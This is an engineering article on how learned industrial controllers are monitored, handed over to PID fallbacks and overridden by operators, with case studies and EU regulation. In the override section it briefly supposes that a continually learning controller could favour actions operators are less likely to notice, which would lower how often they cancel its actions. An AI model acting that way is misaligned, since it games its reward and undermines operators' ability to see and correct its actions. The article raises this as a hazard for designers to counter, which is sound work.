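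The location of the fallback controller matters almost as much as its speed, because an automatic controller behind a slow link does hardly better than a person at the station. The checking interval also matters. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a method that designs a separate backup controller for each checking interval, switches among them to save computing resources, and ensures that one takes over before the equipment leaves its safe region.

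Real installations need further margins. If the thermometer can read 1 °C low and the hot casing warms the gas by another 2 °C after the shaft slows, the monitor has to switch at 143 °C. A compressor fault also changes the threshold. With a clogged cooler, the gas might heat up by 1 °C per second, and the correct threshold would be 142 °C. Even a properly working monitor would then switch too late if it were still set to 146 °C.

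### Looking further ahead

When a monitor interferes only at the last moment, its fallback action is safe but may leave the equipment stuck. Jin and colleagues built a shield that checks whether the learned controller's plan stays recoverable for several steps. If the plan doesn't, the software simulates alternative plans with the shield active, scores them, and takes the first step of the best one.

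The researchers tested this in simulation, on grids of at most 49 cells where a software agent had to reach a goal. After the agent had learned a route on one grid, they put obstacles across it. Without a shield, the agent ran into an obstacle. With an ordinary shield, whose fallback action was to stop, it stopped in front of the obstacle and stayed there. With a shield that looked one step ahead, it found a way around that was on average 6% longer than the shortest possible path. Looking two steps ahead reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

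In a second test, a gate on the learned route stayed shut until the third step. The ordinary shield did best because the agent waited and then went through. Jin and colleagues point out that this was luck, since the detour would have been better if the gate had stayed shut for longer.

Looking further ahead gets harder when other things move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, and the shield must avoid them all. The compressor has the same problem with temperature. If the temperature can rise by 0.5 °C per second, a monitor that looks a minute ahead has to allow for a rise of 30 °C, so it would probably reject almost everything.

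### Bumpless transfer

Switching to the fallback controller can upset the equipment. Suppose the learned controller is running a compressor motor at 78% of full speed when the fallback takes over. If the fallback's first command is 52%, the speed command drops 26 points at once, which could make the compressor surge. *Bumpless transfer* avoids this jump by starting the incoming controller so that its first command equals the outgoing controller's last one.

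Most industrial fallbacks are PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, the ordinary kind of feedback loop. Leaving out the derivative term, the command is

command = *K* × *e* + *I*,

where *e* is the set point minus the measurement, *K* is a fixed gain, and *I* is a running total that grows for as long as the error lasts. Say that the outlet pressure should be 60 bar and is 59, so *e* is 1 bar. With a gain of 2 percentage points per bar and an old value of 50 stored in *I*, the first command is 2 + 50 = 52%.

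The cure is to choose *I* at the moment of transfer:

*I* = last command − *K* × *e* = 78 − 2 = 76.

The first command is then 2 + 76 = 78%, so the motor's speed does not change at the switch. If the pressure is still too low, *I* grows and the speed rises gradually.

A fallback that runs continuously in the background needs the same treatment on every cycle. Suppose the learned controller holds the pressure 1 bar low to save electricity. The idle PID controller measures this as an error, which it can't correct because its commands don't reach the motor. If *I* grows by 0.1 points per second, it gains 60 points in ten minutes, and the PID controller's command soon reaches full speed. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller *track*, which means continually resetting *I* so that its command matches the one the motor is receiving.

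Starting the fallback smoothly can conflict with slowing the compressor quickly. At 146 °C the fallback has to reduce the speed promptly, so it should start at 78% and then slow the shaft as fast as the compressor can tolerate. The 6-second delay includes the time this takes. If a gentler ramp added 10 seconds, the switch would have to happen at 141 °C.

### Fallbacks in operating plants

Google's data centres provide an early example from the field. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that a learned controller was running the cooling in several of them. An earlier version had only made recommendations, and the operators found that carrying these out took too much effort. Every five minutes, the new system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predicted the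 energy use of different settings, and it sent the chosen settings back to the site. The designers listed eight safeguards:

- The software estimated its own uncertainty and dropped actions in which it had low confidence.
- The cloud software checked each action against the operators' list of constraints, and the local control system checked it again against its own.
- The cloud and the site stayed in constant communication.
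- A monitor watched continuously for violations of the safety constraints.
- A violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state.
- The switch was smooth, to prevent sudden changes.
- Conventional rules on site stood ready as a backup.
- A human override was always available and took precedence over the software.

The second check took place on site, so a fault in the cloud could not by itself apply a setting that broke the local rules. The company also kept the controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. The reported saving still rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. This account comes from the developers and does not include how often the automatic switch operated. It shows that a learned controller can run under such safeguards, but not how well they work in an emergency.

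A learned controller has a longer record at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of the column's valves by hand about every 15 minutes because conventional automation had not kept the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. Yokogawa (2022) reported that its learned controller then ran these valves for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. ENEOS Materials, which now owns the former JSR plant, formally adopted the controller in March 2023 after almost a year of further testing, according to Yokogawa (2023).

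The engineers gave the controller authority in stages. They trained it on a simulator and compared its behaviour with past and live plant data. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes how operators then spent six months reviewing each recommendation and typing in the ones they accepted. The controller got direct access to the valves only after this period, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the model "was never the only safety barrier".

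Operators can stop the controller and return to the ordinary control system, which for these two valves presumably means adjusting them by hand again. Manual control is reasonable for a process that people used to correct every 15 minutes, but it would not work for the compressor's temperature. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalled several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. None of them took over. The controller turned out to be right, or at least harmless, but the calls suggest that the operators weren't sure they were allowed to stop it without asking.

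Sakura said the controller has worked for more than four years without problems caused by the model and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa supported the article that reports this. If the record is accurate, it provides a lot of evidence about the learned controller but very little about the fallback.

A third system makes more use of its fallback. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe software that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run in car-industry factories since 2023. It manages more than 200 pairs of models on 10 production lines that process polymers. One model in each pair predicts how the process will behave, and the other chooses the settings. A PID controller always runs in parallel and takes over if the learned controller is unavailable, proposes settings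 outside the permitted range, or is overruled by an operator.

Each product's models are retrained about three times per quarter, and only 78% of the retrained models pass their tests. The PID controller takes over while one model replaces another. It also took over in an early installation where the learned settings went beyond what operators were comfortable with. The company reports that production continued without interruption every time and that learned control has caused no safety incidents.

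The figures also indicate how much consistency a fallback loses. The company measures consistency with an index called *C*pk, the distance from the average output to the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations. It averaged 3.05 under PID control and between 3.37 and 3.81 under learned control. Switching to PID therefore reduces consistency, but the average output stays about nine standard deviations inside the limit. Because the loss is this small, a monitor can be set to switch early. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the results come from the company's internal dashboards and that no outsider has audited them.

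The company also tries to prevent overrides. When its software scores a new controller, half of the score depends on how closely the settings match those that operators already use. In a six-month trial at one factory, where the score left out this term, operators overruled 23% of the controllers in service, although all had met the technical requirements. That figure is rough at best, because the trial covered only 15 controllers and 23% of 15 is not a whole number. The scoring rule may exclude a controller whose different settings would run the line better.

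### Approving a controller before it runs

A Simplex monitor checks individual actions, but an owner also has to decide whether to put a learned controller into service. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this decision with three possible results, and tries it only in simulation.

The owner first describes the conditions the controller must cope with, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. The test counts a controller as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of such conditions, where failing means a poor combined score for limit violations, worst-case behaviour and recovery time. Software stress-tests the controller near the conditions where it begins to fail and estimates its risk, *p*. It then adds a margin, *q*, based on how far similar estimates for 500 other controllers fell short of the truth. The decision is:

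- **Deploy** if *p* + *q* is at most 5%.
- **No-Deploy** if *p* alone is above 5%.
- **Abstain** in all other cases.

With a margin of 2 percentage points, for example, an estimated risk of 2% leads to approval, 4% to abstention and 7% to rejection. When the software abstains, the process runs under a PID controller or model predictive control, a conventional method that uses a model of the process to plan several steps ahead. Abstaining makes the process somewhat less efficient, but a wrong approval could damage the plant, so the test triggers the fallback when the risk estimate is inconclusive.

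Jang and colleagues tried the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, which Alhazmi also used. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases. Its mathematical guarantee is looser than the measured result, limiting the chance that a controller is both approved and unsafe to 10%, provided that the plant's conditions match the owner's description.

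Actual conditions often won't match the description. When the simulated conditions departed from it by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the share at 30% to 9.2%. An approval therefore goes out of date as the plant changes, and the owner still needs a runtime monitor after granting it. Jang and colleagues recommend running a new controller in *shadow mode* first, where it computes commands but does not send them to the equipment. They list human override among the problems they have not solved.

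### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on artificial intelligence in operational technology, much of it about fallback. The agencies say owners should make sure that any process using such software can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so, for example when the software's performance or safety drops too low. The agencies leave the numbers to each owner, who would have to work them out much as in the temperature example.

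The agencies also want owners to add the new ways the software can fail to their existing safety procedures and incident plans, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing it. When buying equipment with built-in learned functions, owners should get the supplier to specify when the functions can be switched off, and keep control of the switch. The agencies advise limiting active control by such software unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. For the compressor's temperature, the automatic fallback has to act first, with a person supervising it, because someone who notices the problem late can't act in time.

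The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing law. Other laws and safety standards may still require some of the same measures.

### How fallbacks fail

A monitor can share a faulty sensor with the controller it supervises. Suppose the compressor's only outlet thermometer reads 10 °C low. The learned controller lets the gas get too hot, and the monitor does not intervene because it receives the same reading. The fallback takes over when the thermometer reads 146 °C, but by then the gas is at 156 °C. The recoverable-region rule does not protect against this error, because it is applied to the monitor's estimate of the equipment's state.

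*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate components remain vulnerable to faults that affect all copies at once, including design errors, and recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The compressor could have a second thermometer of another type on separate wiring. An engineer could also estimate the outlet temperature from the inlet temperature and the two pressures, since compressing a gas heats it by a predictable amount. If the values disagree, the monitor should act on the higher one, although this will cause some needless switches when a sensor fails and reads too high. CISA suggests that control room staff practice checking the software against other evidence, including their own senses.

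Another failure is *chattering*, or rapid switching between the learned controller and the fallback. The fallback takes over at 146 °C and cools the gas to 145.9 °C. If the monitor then reinstates the learned controller, the temperature climbs back to 146 °C within a check or two. With a check every 2 seconds, control could switch up to 30 times a minute, wearing out the recycle valve and confusing anyone watching. Jin and colleagues warn of such oscillation in shields that interfere as little as possible, and Jäger and colleagues name chattering as a drawback of safety filters, which correct the learned controller's commands continuously. The usual remedy is a gap between the temperature at which the fallback takes over and the temperature at which it hands back control. The fallback might take over at 146 °C and keep control until the gas has stayed below 135 °C for ten minutes.

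A fallback that never runs can stop working without anyone noticing. A valve seizes, a software update breaks a connection, or the PID settings no longer suit a compressor that the crew has rebuilt. Suppose such hidden faults occur on average once in ten years. If nobody tests the fallback, the probability that it has failed after four years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. With prompt repair, it is unavailable about 5% of the time on average if tested yearly, and about 0.4% if tested monthly. The test has to actually transfer control to the fallback, since a green status light may show only that the fallback's computer has power.

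CISA warns that staff who rely on such software may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails. In Yokkaichi, operators once adjusted the two valves dozens of times a day, but anyone who joined the team after 2022 may never have done it for a full shift. The plant could keep operators in practice by switching the learned controller off for a few hours now and then, though this would use some extra steam.

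## Controls for overriding an automatic action

Operators in Yokkaichi override the learned controller by switching it off, which is more than they need if they object to a single action. An override can also cancel one command, cap a set point or stop the whole machine. These controls act at different points between the software and the motor, and the position of each control determines what it replaces and which faults can disable it.

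### Five forms of override

Suppose a learned controller sets the compressor's speed and recycle-valve position to save electricity, and a separate fault detector can announce a slow-down. A PID loop is on standby to hold the outlet pressure. The operator has five ways to intervene.

| Control | What it replaces | What keeps running | Where the command enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Every command to turn the shaft | Oil pump, cooling, safety instrumented system | The motor drive or breaker, through separate wiring |
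| Automatic-to-manual switch | Speed commands from the learned controller and the PID loop | Surge protection, alarms, safety instrumented system | The output of the local controller |
| Cancel one action | The announced slow-down | Everything else, including the detector | A gate between the software and the local controller |
| Limit on a set point | Any speed command above the limit | The learned controller, below the limit | A limiter in the local controller |
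| Disable one learned function | The learned controller | The fault detector, and the PID loop that takes over | A selector switch in the local controller |

The emergency stop is wired separately so that it works even if the computers fail. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets rules for emergency stops and applies from 20 January 2027. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, so the compressor's oil pump has to stay on. Manufacturers may omit the device if it would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

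Switching to manual gives the operator every task the software was doing. On a compressor, an operator who only wanted to change the speed must then also hold the outlet pressure. Surge protection should stay automatic because it reacts faster than a person can. The change to manual also needs bumpless transfer so that the speed doesn't jump.

Cancelling an automatic action does not remove what triggered it, so a minute later the detector still computes the same high score and may announce the slow-down again. The cancellation therefore needs a duration, such as an hour, and a condition that ends it early, such as vibration rising by another millimetre per second.

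A limit on a set point can have side effects. For example, if the operator caps the compressor's speed at 80% and this is too slow to supply the next station, the learned controller may close the recycle valve so that more of the gas reaches the pipeline. This reduces the flow through the compressor and brings it closer to surge. The operator should see a prediction of such effects before confirming the limit. The learned controller also needs to receive the limit as an input, or it will keep planning for speeds above the cap.

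Disabling one function is safe only if the others don't depend on it. If a compressor's fault detector uses a load estimate that the learned controller calculates, switching off the controller also disables the detector. Engineers can find these dependencies by switching off each function in turn before the compressor goes into service.

### Keeping the override out of the learned software

The cheapest way to build a cancel button is to have it send a message to the learned software, which then withdraws its command. This works in demonstrations, when the software is running properly. If the software has frozen, it never reads the message, and if a fault has corrupted its estimate of the plant's state, it may also mishandle the message.

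Ordinary reliability figures understate how often an override button that depends on the software will fail when it is needed. Suppose the software is frozen 0.1% of the time. The button would pass 999 out of 1,000 tests made at random moments. But operators mostly reach for the button when the software is misbehaving, and on one in five of those occasions the software might be frozen and the button would fail.

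The operator's command should go to a gate or selector in the local controller, downstream of the learned software. While the override is active, the gate or selector blocks the software's commands. A remote operator's command still has to cross the communication link, so the station also needs its own override control.

Pilots have met the same problem with conventional automation. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes the crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994. The copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed the controls forward to continue the landing. On the A300 of that time, pushing the controls did not override the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed,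 killing 264 people. The crew could have disengaged the autopilot but did not realize they needed to. An override should therefore respond to what an alarmed person is likely to try first.

If a controller keeps learning in service and its score depends on the energy it saves, every cancelled action lowers the score. The controller might then learn to prefer actions that operators rarely cancel, either because these actions are better or because they are harder to notice. The Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem by requiring manufacturers to prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes that a machine makes while learning.

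### From request to end

An override changes who controls the equipment for a limited time, and the control system has to keep track of it throughout. Suppose that the operator wants to keep the compressor at full speed because the next station is short of a machine. The override passes through five states:

1. *Requested.* At 02:13, the operator selects "hold at 100%" for compressor 2 and a duration of one hour.
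2. *Authorized.* The control system confirms that this operator may give the command and that nobody else's command conflicts with it.
3. *Active.* The gate blocks the detector's slow-down. Every screen that displays the compressor also displays the hold, the operator's name and the time left.
4. *Expiring.* At 03:08, an alert asks the operator to renew the hold or let it lapse.
5. *Ended.* At 03:13, the gate opens. If the detector's score is still high, the software announces the slow-down again and starts a new veto window.

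The hold can also end early if the operator withdraws it or the safety instrumented system stops the shaft. If an override switched off a learned controller, the controller may need further checks before it resumes.

The emergency stop skips the second state so that a person who sees danger does not have to log in. Under the Machinery Regulation, the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it permits a restart but does not start the equipment.

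Who can issue other overrides should depend on what they cancel or disable and for how long. The operator on shift could cancel a slow-down, while disabling the learned controller for a week might need a supervisor's approval because it affects later shifts. Every approval adds to the takeover time, so a command that has to work within 30 seconds can't depend on a second person's approval.

An override's scope should be as narrow as its purpose allows. For example, "Hold at 100%" blocks slow-downs that the bearing detector signals, but the temperature monitor must still be able to activate the fallback controller. If a button is labelled only "override", the operator may assume the wrong scope.

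Commands from different control positions can conflict, as when a technician beside the compressor sets it to 50% while the remote operator is holding it at 100%. The Machinery Regulation requires that using one control position lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Stopping also takes priority over starting. Therefore, only one person at a time can set the speed, but anyone at a control position can stop the machine.

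This order of priority does not settle whether an operator in manual mode should have priority over the monitor in a Simplex design. A faulty thermometer could prevent the operator from running a healthy compressor if the monitor always has priority, but a mistaken command could overheat the gas if the operator always does. One compromise is to let the operator overrule the monitor after an explicit warning, while keeping the safety instrumented system as a backup to both.

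The connection to the person who ordered a hold can also fail during the hold. The hold's timer should therefore run at the station, like the veto countdown, and the station should end the hold if the link is down for longer than a set period. The Machinery Regulation is stricter for remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. For the compressor, falling back to the 70% mode would be enough.

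The regulation also requires the control system to be able to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload of such software. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, it must also keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for a year. These records exist only to prove conformity when an authority asks for them. An owner who wants to learn from overrides has to record more, such as the sensor readings at the time, the action the software selected, the operator's reason and how the override ended.

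### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* occurs when a person is mistaken about which mode the equipment is in. The person may then give a command that has an unintended effect or wait for an action that never comes. On the compressor, an operator might type "70" to slow the shaft to 70%. If the controller is in pressure mode, the same entry could mean 70 bar, and the motor would speed up.

A similar mix-up contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992. According to Olson, the crew tried to program a glide path of about 3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that took the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. An aircraft on a 3-degree path at an approach speed of 150 knots descends about 800 feet per minute. The A320 descended roughly four times as fast as intended and crashed several miles short of the runway.

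Separate entry fields with units would help prevent this, as would a preview such as "speed will rise from 78% to 96%". The mode should appear next to the field, where the operator is already looking. Olson links many mode errors to indications that did not attract pilots' attention and to modes that changed without a command from the crew. Any automatic change of mode on the compressor should therefore produce a notice, even if the operator does not need to act.

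Operators also need to see what the automation is doing within a mode. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) describes the introduction of automated process control in steel plants in the 1970s. Supervisors could barely see what the controls were doing and did not know how a manual command would interfere with an automatic correction under way. They frequently left problems to escalate.

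Operators can also be unable to see how close the controls are to their limits. When an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 off San Francisco, the autopilot kept the wings level with steadily increasing force. The crew could not easily see this, and when they disengaged the autopilot, they were surprised by how much force they needed. According to Olson, the aircraft lost 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered. A compressor operator about to switch to manual should be able to see, for example, that the recycle valve is already 95% open.

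Giving the automation new instructions can be harder than switching it off. Olson cites a study of pilots in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, and the rest taking manual control. Similarly, an operator who wants the compressor to run at 85% until the technician arrives might easily cancel the slow-down but be unable to find out how to give the software that instruction. Commands for the most likely alternatives should be ready in advance.

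### Bypassing a protective function

The overrides described so far leave the safety instrumented system in place, but a bypass disables part of it. Suppose a technician has to test the vibration probe that triggers the shutdown at 11 millimetres per second. Shaking the probe would stop the compressor, so the technician bypasses the shutdown first.

Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, a bypass is an exception that needs its own controls. The plant must have written procedures for setting and removing bypasses, protect the bypass switches with keys or passwords, make sure that operators know when a bypass is active, and set a maximum duration. The process may continue to run during the bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough. On the compressor, these could include running at 70%,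 reading the vibration from a second probe and posting someone at the stop button.

The time limit matters because people forget to remove bypasses. Suppose the compressor needs its vibration shutdown once every ten years on average. During an eight-hour bypass, the probability of needing it is about 1 in 11,000. If the technician forgets to remove the bypass and nobody notices for six months, the probability rises to about 5%. The 1 in 11,000 figure is probably too low, because technicians tend to test probes when something already looks wrong.

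Redundant sensors make it possible to bypass one sensor without disabling the shutdown. Suppose a shutdown uses three probes and stops the shaft when any two exceed the limit. When engineers bypass one probe, they can let either remaining probe stop the machine, which keeps the protection but makes false stops more likely. They can instead require both probes to exceed the limit, which avoids false stops, but then a single failed probe would disable the shutdown. The first arrangement is safer for a machine that can stop without danger.

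When machinery has to run with a protective device disabled, the Machinery Regulation requires the mode selector to disable all other control modes, allow hazardous movements only while a person holds down a control, keep those movements to reduced-risk conditions, and prevent the machine's sensors from triggering them. If a machine can't meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other measures that keep the work area safe. A learned controller that starts movements by itself could not run under the four conditions, because a person must hold down a control during any hazardous movement.

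### Limits that nobody can override

Some protective functions should have no override in normal operation. When a gas compressor's vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second, the operator has little time to think, the instrument readings may be confusing, and there is strong pressure to keep the gas flowing. Engineers set the limit beforehand, without that pressure, and a false stop costs far less than a wrecked compressor.

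Olson gives the main argument against such limits, which is that designers can't foresee every situation, so an operator may someday have a good reason to exceed a limit. The operator is then responsible for the outcome without having the authority to change it. As an example, Olson attributes the 1988 crash of an A320 during a demonstration flight in France to flight limits that the pilot could not override. This example is weak because French investigators concluded that the plane crashed because it flew too low and too slowly with its engines at idle, and power was applied too late.

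The case for an override is stronger when the protective action can itself cause harm. Stopping a compressor is safe as long as the oil pump runs, so a limit that operators cannot override is easy to defend. An automatic command that pushes an aircraft's nose down is dangerous near the ground, as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed, and pilots need a quick way to stop it. Before removing an override, engineers should therefore consider what happens if the automatic action occurs at the wrong moment.

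Software can also limit a person's authority without blocking any command. In a study that Olson cites, pilots used a flight-planning aid whose workings were too complex for them to check. They were free to refuse its suggestions but had no practical way to tell when they should, and they often followed risky ones that ignored the projected track of hazardous weather.

### Consent compared with veto

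The two middle grades of authority are "act on consent" and "act unless vetoed". The first looks safer, but a person may approve a proposal without understanding it.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts and did not stop the proposed action, especially under time pressure.

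Pilots did worst when the automation carried out an instruction badly, and they were most likely to miss the problem when it did more than they expected. Olson's review describes a flight computer that can cause this. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, on the assumption that they no longer apply. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the restrictions still apply, but pilots often don't notice that they are gone. Olson and Sarter attributed the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

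*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly favoured automation that could not act without their approval, most often because they wanted to stay in control. Under high time pressure or workload, or for less critical tasks, their preference shifted towards automation that could act on its own. Automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point, and a substantial number found automation too easy to override, too difficult to override, or both.

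The two arrangements can be compared with some algebra. Let *a* be the probability that the operator answers in time, and *d* the probability that an operator who answers recognizes a wrong proposal. A wrong action then goes ahead with probability

- *a* × (1 − *d*) under consent, because someone has to approve it by mistake;
- 1 − *a* × *d* under veto, because it proceeds unless someone answers and recognizes the error.

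Under consent, an action goes ahead only if the operator approves it. Under veto, it goes ahead unless the operator rejects it. Consent therefore stops more wrong actions than veto only when nobody answers, and in those cases it also blocks the right ones. Suppose that operators answer 90% of the time and, when they answer, recognize 60% of wrong proposals. A wrong action then goes ahead 36% of the time under consent and 46% under veto. The 10-point difference equals the share of proposals that go unanswered, regardless of how often operators recognize wrong ones. If better displays raised the recognition rate to 90%, the figures would fall to 9% and 19%. In this example, better displays prevent more errors than switching from veto to consent.

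This assumes that the arrangement does not affect how carefully people check, which may be wrong. Operators who approve fifty proposals a shift may start to approve them by habit, while operators with a veto may stop reading the notices. The experiment had no veto condition, so it could not test this.

A veto also forces the operator to decide early. Dekker and Woods prepared air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary, then had them work through simulated incidents together. The controllers liked the idea of intervening early, but it was hard to justify because it would reduce the number of aircraft the airspace could handle, and hard to do because of their workload. Intervening late was just as hard, because they had to take over a situation that might already be getting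 worse. An automatic warning didn't solve the problem, since its threshold usually came too early or too late. The compressor's operator faces the same choice at 02:11, but slowing to 70% reduces what is lost by deciding early.

### How long the veto window should be

A longer veto window gives more operators time to respond, but it delays the action when the software is right. An invented example shows how to weigh the extra response time against the delay.

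Suppose that response times follow a *lognormal distribution*, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most people answer fairly quickly and a few take very long. Let the median be 40 seconds and the spread of the logarithms, σ, be 0.8. The share of operators who answer within *t* seconds is

Φ(ln(*t* ÷ 40) ÷ 0.8),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For 60 seconds, the value is 0.51 and the share is 69%. For 120 seconds, it is 1.37 and the share is 92%. Getting from 92% to 99% takes more than another two minutes, because the slowest answers are very slow.

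Suppose the software announces a slow-down because an oil filter seems to be clogging. In 80% of cases the filter is clogging, and each second of delay adds 10 to the cost of wear. In the other 20%, the slow-down is unnecessary and costs 5,000 unless the operator cancels it. Assume for now that every operator who responds in time recognizes a false announcement, and that none confirms a correct one early.

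Extending the window from 60 to 120 seconds costs 600 for each correct announcement. For each false one, it raises the chance of a cancellation by 22 percentage points, which saves about 1,100 on average. There are four correct announcements for every false one, so the longer window costs 2,400 for every 1,100 or so it saves. The table gives the average total cost per announcement for this case and for two other rates of wear.

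| Veto window | Wear of 1 per second | Wear of 10 per second | Wear of 100 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 s | 664 | 880 | 3,040 |
| 60 s | 354 | 786 | 5,106 |
| 120 s | 181 | 1,045 | 9,685 |
| 300 s | 246 | 2,406 | 24,006 |

A two-minute veto window is the cheapest in the table for slow wear, and a one-minute window is the cheapest for moderate wear. For fast wear, the software should act at once and let the operator reverse the action afterwards. Using the same veto window for every action on a machine would therefore be wrong for most of them.

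The example overestimates how reliably operators would cancel a false announcement. If only 60% of those who answer recognize that the announcement is false, a two-minute window leads to cancellation in about 55% of cases instead of 92%. The lognormal curve also leaves out operators who never answer because they are away from the screen or the link is down. Communication delays shorten the window further. If a notice can take 60 seconds to reach a remote control room, a two-minute countdown at the station may leave the operator only one minute, and the share who answer in time drops to 69%.

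The median of 40 seconds covers only the time to notice the message and decide. An operator who wants to compare two vibration probes or call a technician needs several minutes. A plant should measure its own response times, including the time for such checks, before it sets an override window.

### Override in European law

The Machinery Regulation covers machinery sold or put into service in the European Union, with exceptions such as road vehicles, aircraft and ships. It replaces a 2006 directive. There is no transitional period between the two, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a notice from the agricultural machinery industry.

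The regulation's most specific rules on remote override apply to autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, such a machine needs a *supervisory function* that lets a remote supervisor receive information and give a few orders. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and an alert when a situation requires intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

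The function may only allow the supervisor to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must perform its safety functions itself, even while following a remote order, so the supervisor can't make it move through an obstacle. The supervisor may give these orders only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through cameras, and while the protective devices work. Read literally, this condition also applies to the order to stop. A manufacturer would therefore have to make sure the machine stops on its own when the supervisor loses the camera image.

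These rules do not cover stationary machines such as the compressor, but further provisions apply to any machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also give operators a comprehensible account of what it will do and why. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so manufacturers may disagree about whether the term covers a model that stops learning before delivery.

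Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article sets no response times, so a provider still has to work out whether a person can act soon enough.

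Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable and the relation between the two laws. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because they are regulated products or parts of them.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act applies in full, so machine makers will meet the substance of Article 14 through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation for high-risk systems that are machines or safety components of machines, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, only the existing rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation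 2023/1230*, harmonized standards for artificial intelligence under the regulation are not yet available. Once the new requirements apply, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until equivalent ones exist for machinery.

The move may leave a gap in the duties of organizations that use these machines. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Omnibus does not include Article 26 among the provisions that the Commission must carry over. A machine could therefore have an excellent override without machinery law requiring its operator to have any particular skills, although national rules on workplace safety may cover this.

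A gas compressor could also fall under the AI Act directly. Annex III includes systems used as safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating or electricity. A learned controller that only saves electricity probably doesn't count as one, but a learned function that protects the pipeline might. If it does, Article 14 would apply to it from December 2027.

### Testing an override

Before the compressor goes into service, engineers should try every override in every mode and measure the time from the command to its effect on the shaft. The most informative tests are those with the learned software broken. Engineers can freeze it, make it repeat an old command, or have it send a stream of extreme commands, and then check that the cancel button and the selector still work. They should also cut the communication link during a hold, issue conflicting commands from two positions, and let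 an override expire with nobody present.

Repeated tests of an override give only limited assurance. If it works 59 times in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that it works at least 95% of the time under the same conditions. To claim 99% reliability with the same confidence, they need 299 successes in a row. Engineers can easily run that many software tests, but repeated full emergency stops wear out the machine. Tests run while the software is working normally also can't show whether the override button works when the software freezes.

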